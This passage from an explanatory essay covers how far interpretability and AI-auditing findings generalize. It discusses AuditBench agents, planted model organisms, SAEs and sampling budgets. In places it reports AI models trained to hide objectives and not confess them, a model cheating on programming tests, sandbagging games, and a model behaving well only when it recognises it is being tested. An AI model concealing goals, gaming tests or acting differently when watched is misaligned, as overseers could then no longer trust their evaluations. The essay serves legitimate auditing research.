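The training method affected the agent's success about as much as the tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, compared with 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then with KTO.

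The agent audited every model 16 times with each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. These runs are not independent tests, because each model was measured repeatedly and the four models with the same behaviour have a lot in common. If they were independent, a success rate of 35.5% would have a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. With chat only, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

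The design effect for prompts from one template also applies to runs on the same behaviour. If the correlation between those runs is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.5 = 32.5, the effective sample size is 28 and the standard error is 9 points. The smaller standard error is right for a claim about only these 56 models, but the larger one is more realistic for a claim about hidden behaviours in general. Calculating it this way still means treating the 14 behaviours as a random sample.

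Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because the agent used every tool on the same models, but a tool can help with one behaviour and hurt with another. Access to Petri's reports raised the number of successes on deference to users from 17 to 41, but lowered it on animal welfare from 60 to 37. If the difference between two configurations had a standard deviation of 30 points across behaviours, the average difference over 14 behaviours would have a standard error of 8 points. The best tool's lead of 22.5 points would then be convincing, but Petri's deficit of 4.6 points could easily disappear with a different set of 14 behaviours.

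The overall averages also depend on the mix of training methods. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies about 31% on those trained on conversations. If a quarter of the models, instead of half, had been trained on documents, its overall score would have been about 45% rather than 58%. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

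A newer method shows a similar pattern. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and isolates the largest change. The method greatly improved results on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but results stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations.

More runs can't fix AuditBench's remaining limits. Its main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and one agent, whose blind spots could affect all 896 runs. Every model tested has a hidden behaviour, and up to nine of the agent's ten guesses can be wrong without penalty, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

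### Why did SAEs help human auditors but not the agent?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four groups of models, but they describe one case where an SAE helped. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it.

This difference has a p-value of about 0.015 by Fisher's test, but it is one of 672 possible comparisons between a tool and chat alone (12 tools on 56 models). The model was also one of 12 that the team had used to tune the tools, including the filter on the SAE's output. The benefit may still be real, since the SAE's output included features about AI governance and the agent followed them up. But three other tools did much better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes in 16.

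The result doesn't contradict the 2025 game, because the SAEs were trained and used differently. The human teams had SAEs trained on data that included the fictional documents, and they could read the documents that activated a feature. The agent received a filtered list of feature labels from an SAE trained on ordinary Llama, and it had no training data to search.

The agent's skill also limited the results. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced labels about the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have succeeded with the same labels. We can therefore learn little about SAEs in general from one agent using one kind of SAE, or from two human teams succeeding with one model.

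### Planting the same objective in another model

Anthropic did not release the version of Claude with the planted objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, using the same fictional documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Llama also learned to exploit errors it had not practised exploiting, so the approach works in at least two models.

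Some of the auditing results did not carry over from Claude to Llama. In the original study, asking Claude to write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. After Llama was trained against confessions, both techniques had success rates near zero in 100 attempts each.

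For the first technique, 100 attempts are too few to compare Llama with Claude, because a technique that works 1.2% of the time will fail 100 times in a row about 30% of the time. The second technique was less effective on Llama, since 100 failures would be extremely unlikely if its success rate were still 11.4%. The two models differ in design, size and training, and the replication can't show which of these differences was responsible.

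The researchers also found an SAE feature that was active when Llama exploited several of the errors and when it read the fictional documents. The SAE came from ordinary Llama, where the feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. An auditor who saw only that description might well have ignored the feature. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so their work adds a second planted model to the evidence but no new auditing teams. They also don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

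### Do planted behaviours resemble accidental ones?

Auditors ultimately want to find behaviours that nobody planted. Even a perfect success rate on planted models would be of limited use if accidental behaviours were harder to find. There are several reasons to think planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 planted models. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. This difference often revealed what the planted model had learned, even though the text was unrelated. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's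 general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models.

The traces probably arise because all the training examples share a topic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from generated documents, so the study is stronger evidence about models of this kind than about other planted models.

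The method used to plant a behaviour affects how easily interpretability tools can recover it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, in two small base models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools still recovered the quirk far more easily from some of the 61 resulting models than from others.

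No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to detect across different quirks, tools and base models. Quirks were often harder to find with the tools when the researchers had worked them into the base model's original training data, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise. They were usually harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A game with one planted model samples only one of these methods, so its result could depend heavily on which method was used.

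Planted models can also be unrealistically hard to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 released models with hidden decision rules and found that their training had damaged other abilities. On average, the models kept 86% of the base model's score for chat quality. When the researchers retrained them with DPO, much of the damage disappeared. The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to be those where one tool, the logit lens, became better at revealing the rule. (The logit lens converts activations from the middle of a network into the words they favour.)

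This is only a correlation, but it means researchers can't correct for the artificiality of planted models by assuming that real audits are harder by some fixed amount. The direction of the error may depend on the model and the tool. AISI makes a similar point in its summary of its game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to reason about when to do it, which could make it easier to catch than the planted ones.

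The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Three tools that had each helped auditors in earlier games with planted models did not improve Karvonen and colleagues' predictions of the effects of prompt edits. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a secret, so this doesn't prove that the tools work only on planted behaviours. Still, success in a game is weak evidence that a tool will help with natural behaviours.

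AuditBench accidentally included an unplanted behaviour. An AI model that read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts found that some planted models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with KTO. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the problem to an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Faults like this, whose cause researchers can confirm afterwards, could usefully supplement planted behaviours as tests of auditing tools, but this one could be found by reading ordinary transcripts, without interpretability.

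## When should a claim be limited to the setting tested?

Many interpretability studies have a large sample at one level and a sample of one at another. Wang and colleagues had 100,000 sentences but mainly one model, and AuditBench had 896 runs per configuration but mainly one AI auditor. To decide how far the conclusions of such a study reach, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Name the population that the claim covers at each level, from prompts and templates to training runs, model families and auditors.
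2. Count how many independent cases the study sampled at each level.
3. Where the count is one, limit the claim to that case, unless there is an independent reason to expect other cases to be similar.

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics about measurement, can help with the first step. It deals with how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher would have accepted just as readily. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, applies this to the choice of model. The models used are a sample if others would have been acceptable as graders, but they are "fixed" if the researcher cares only about those specific models, and the claim is then about that set.

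Testing more than one case is only a minimum, because a sample of one gives no information about how much cases vary and a sample of two gives very little. If the effect is normally distributed across models and the observed standard deviation is s, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 9s on each side of the observed average with two models, 2.5s with three and 1.2s with five.

### Good reasons to extrapolate

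One independent reason, meaning one that doesn't rely on the study's own results, is that other models were trained under the same pressure. Most text repeats names and phrases, so almost any language model can lower its training loss by learning to continue them. We can therefore expect induction heads, or something that does the same job, in a model nobody has examined. But training rewards only the output, so a shared pressure is better evidence for a shared ability than for a shared mechanism. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to combine permutations all learned the task, but they used different representations.

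A mathematical argument can also justify extrapolation, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the differences are varied enough, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method can't separate them. Anyone applying the theorem in a new setting therefore has to check that its assumptions hold there. The theorem also doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. Testing that would take an intervention.

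The third reason to extend a claim beyond the setting tested is that similar extrapolations have usually held up. Suppose researchers have tested whether ten findings about attention heads in small models also hold in larger models of the same family, and nine did. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 60% to 98%, so an eleventh finding will probably carry over too. The record has to include failures, which researchers may not publish, and it has to cover the same kind of extrapolation. Some truth probes have worked well on new kinds of factual statement but failed on role-play, so success on new factual statements is a poor reason to expect success on role-play.

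### Matching the wording to the evidence

Limiting a claim to one model doesn't help if the claim is too strong even for that model. Joshi and colleagues classify evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose three rungs are observation, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
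|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations at one layer predict refusal | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention: replacing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new ways of evading safeguards |
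| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The change would work on other prompts |

A counterfactual claim is on the highest rung of the causal ladder, but it covers only one prompt, so stronger causal evidence doesn't necessarily have a wider scope. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't replay a patient's illness with a different treatment. The harder problem is deciding what else to hold fixed, since different choices can give different answers.

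Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and classified 53.5% as worded more strongly than the method supported (95% interval 44% to 63%, adjusted for several claims coming from the same paper). The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

The percentage depends heavily on how one reads certain words. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main classification with human oversight. When the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rung. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist at the end of the paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The study is good evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues stress that it is not evidence that half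 the field's findings are wrong. Their checklist is still useful, and ends with a line for the author to complete, "This applies to: (and not beyond)", with the example "GPT-2 small, English subject-verb agreement".

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another have to state the assumptions under which their data would show this. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. A large patching effect can't confirm this, because the effect could have travelled through that pathway. Lin and Liu use the term "validation metric substitution" for reporting a score, such as the size of a patching effect, as causal support without stating the assumptions.

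Lin and Liu first audited ten papers they had chosen deliberately, then audited 30 papers using two human coders. None of the 30 had a dedicated section on these assumptions. Between 19 and 26 substituted a validation metric, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

The coders who found zero in 30 saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. The smaller audit, which did consider the main text, found no dedicated section in any of its ten papers but partial discussion of the assumptions in six. One person coded the ten papers, which weren't a random sample, so the true rate across the field is unknown.

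The proposal doesn't depend on the rate. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions. They also want authors to test those assumptions or say what would count against them, and to explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge that this could become boilerplate. Still, a specific list would help anyone applying a finding to another model know what to check there.

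In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a parameter that researchers estimate from data. The researcher first chooses a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q), over questions q drawn from μ.

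The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. If several tie, the data can't determine which is right, and the researcher should report all of them.

The questions we ask about a network affect whether there is a single best explanation. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and either is enough for a task. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, and both together. If we ask only whether the circuit can do the task, all three are correct. If we also ask what happens when A is disabled, the A-only circuit is wrong, because it predicts failure and the network still succeeds. Asking the same about B rules out the B-only circuit, leaving the one with both.

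Méloux and colleagues' framework makes part of a claim's scope explicit, because the researcher has to specify which inputs and questions the explanation covers. But it takes one network as given, so a claim about other seeds or model families would also require sampling across those. They call the framework tentative and leave to future work the question of which interpretability tasks have a unique answer.

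### One overclaim, three versions

"Language models represent deception linearly" sets no limit on the models or the kinds of deception, and "represent" suggests that the models use the information. Here are three invented sets of evidence, each with a claim that it could support:

| Evidence | Matching claim |
|---|---|
| One chat model and 1,000 answers from five templates, half of them lies that the prompt requested. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out answers. | "In this model, a linear probe distinguishes requested lies from honest answers on prompts from these five templates." |
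| The same model and 12 kinds of deception. Probes trained on 11 kinds detect the twelfth in 10 of 12 cases, and adding the probe's direction makes the model deceive more often in those 10. | "In this model, linear probes detected 10 of 12 kinds of deception that were missing from their training data, and their directions affected how often the model deceived." |
| The second set of tests, repeated on ten chat models from ten developers. Nine give similar results. | "In nine of ten chat models, linear probes detected most kinds of deception missing from their training data, and their directions affected how often the model deceived." |

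The first study may have found a direction for following instructions, because the prompt requested every lie. The second rules out many such alternative explanations, but only in one model. The third supports a claim about how common the result is, but if the ten models were a random sample, the true share of models that show it could still be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

None of the three claims implies that deception is linear. Joshi and colleagues point out that a linear probe finds the single most predictive direction even when a concept occupies several dimensions. Adding a direction can also change more than one concept at once.

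### Small samples in psychology

Some reliable findings in psychology come from very few people. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) note that Hermann Ebbinghaus studied forgetting entirely on himself, and that Gustav Fechner did most of his perception experiments the same way. Vision researchers still often publish results from two or three observers, who each complete a very large number of trials. Smith and Little see no sign that this practice has caused a replication crisis.

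Their explanation is that each person serves as a separate replication. In one simulation, each of four people completed 400 trials in each of four conditions. Tests on individuals detected an effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A test on the group average had power close to 1 if all four had the effect, but only about 0.3 if one of them didn't. Unlike the individual tests, it also couldn't show that the people differed.

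This is a strong argument for studying a few models in depth. Researchers can test a model on thousands of prompts without fatigue affecting the results, and results for each model are more informative than an average over all of them. But Smith and Little suggest testing between four and a dozen people, while many interpretability findings come from one model and so include no replication across models. Vision researchers also have precise measurements, theories that make numerical predictions, and long experience of observers giving similar results. Interpretability researchers can measure effects precisely, but separately trained models agree on only some findings. Smith and Little recommend larger samples when the goal is to estimate a property of a population.

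A single patient with brain damage can refute a neuropsychological theory, provided the result is robust. One such theory held that difficulty with speech sounds causes an inability to read made-up words. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describe a patient, H.B., who had severe difficulty with speech sounds but read made-up words normally. Testing a predicted correlation between two symptoms, however, takes a series of patients.

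How researchers choose the series also matters. An earlier study supporting the theory had selected patients for their reading problems, so it could not have included anyone like H.B. An interpretability study has the same flaw if researchers look for a feature only in models that deceive, because they will miss any model that has the feature but never deceives.

Neuropsychologists also have a reason for studying single cases that doesn't apply to neural networks. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* explains that natural brain injuries are never exactly alike, which makes it hard to form comparable groups. In a network, a researcher can disable the same component on as many prompts as needed. Even in neuropsychology, a single case was often only the start. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism*, Paul Broca followed his 1861 patient with eight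 others who had lost their speech, all with similar damage.

### The cost of more models

Retraining a large model just to change its seed can be prohibitively expensive. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which studies how to divide spending between two kinds of training data, reports this problem in its own experiments. It used three seeds to check findings from a single seed. The main trends were stable, but error bars for every experiment were too expensive.

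Psychologists raise the same objection about expensive methods. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* replies that an underpowered study is unlikely to add much insight, however good the excuse. That is too harsh for a study of one large model, which can have high power for claims about that model if it uses many varied prompts. Cost is a good reason to study only one model, but it doesn't justify claims about others. A team that can't afford a second seed can limit its claim to the model it tested, or test the main result on smaller models with several public seeds.

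### Is it enough for a tool to work?

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should judge methods by their success on well-chosen tasks instead of trying to explain a whole network. In an example they give from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The finding was useful even though nobody knew whether the same vector would work in another model.

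This argument is right if a tool has only one job and researchers can test it on that job. Usually, though, people want to use a tool on cases they haven't tested, so "it works" is a claim about a wider population of cases. Nanda and colleagues accept this, and warn that a lie detector could get excellent scores by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. They had also expected SAE-based probes to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. They hold projects on tiny models such as GPT-2 small, and on planted models, to a higher standard because the results may be quirks that don't generalize.

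Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if the task depends on something that also matters outside it. Knowing the mechanism could help predict when a tool will fail, but a researcher can also learn this by testing the tool in varied settings, so an explanation isn't always necessary.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team wants to estimate how much a certain intervention changes the probability of the right answer, on average across models and prompts. It tests F model families with R training runs in total, and gives every model the same N prompts from T templates. If the levels vary independently, the variance of the estimate is

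σ²_family/F + σ²_run/R + σ²_template/T + σ²_prompt/N.

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when the number of cases at each level is proportional to σ/√c, where c is the cost of one more case. The team should therefore buy more at levels that vary a lot or cost little. Invented figures show how this works:

| Level | Standard deviation σ, in percentage points | Cost c of one more | σ/√c |
|---|---|---|---|
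| Family | 6 | $400 | 0.3 |
| Training run | 6 | $100 | 0.6 |
| Template | 10 | $25 | 2 |
| Prompt | 30 | $1 | 30 |

With $5,200, the team can afford 20 times the numbers in the last column, or 6 families, 12 training runs, 40 templates and 600 prompts. The variance is 36/6 + 36/12 + 100/40 + 900/600 = 13, so the standard error is 3.6 percentage points.

A more common design would use one model and five templates and spend the remaining $4,575 on prompts. For the same broad claim, its standard error would be 9.6 points. If the team treated all the prompts as independent and ignored the other levels, it would report a standard error of about 0.5 points.

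The best design depends on the claim. If the claim covers only one model, the terms for families and runs disappear, and the team can spend the money on templates and prompts:

| Population of models | Families | Runs per family | Templates | Prompts per template | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 | 117 | 15 | 1.2 points |
| All runs of one training recipe | 1 | 20 | 69 | 15 | 2.0 points |
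| Many families | 6 | 2 | 40 | 15 | 3.6 points |

The number of prompts per template is the same in every row, because it depends only on those two levels. With ρ as the correlation between prompts from the same template, it is

√((c_template/c_prompt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Here ρ is 0.1, so the best number of prompts is 15. If ρ were 0.5, it would be 5. Medical researchers face similar choices when they randomise groups of patients instead of individuals. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) extends such calculations to groups that differ in cost, as models do.

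The formula leaves out interactions, such as a template that works well in one model and badly in another. It also treats the families as a random sample, but the available models aren't a random sample. The team won't know the standard deviations in advance, so it has to estimate them in a pilot study with at least two cases at every level the claim covers.

The best use of additional model calls can change when one source of variation, such as new questions, runs out. Messing divided a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, between questions, wordings of the prompt and repeated answers. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan added questions first. After using all 200 available questions, it added new wordings, which roughly halved the error compared with simpler plans.

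Interpretability researchers can run out of seeds in the same way. Only ten public runs exist for each of the smaller Pythia sizes. If runs vary by 6 points, as in the example, the standard error for a claim about the training recipe can't fall below 6/√10 ≈ 1.9 points, however many templates and prompts researchers add.
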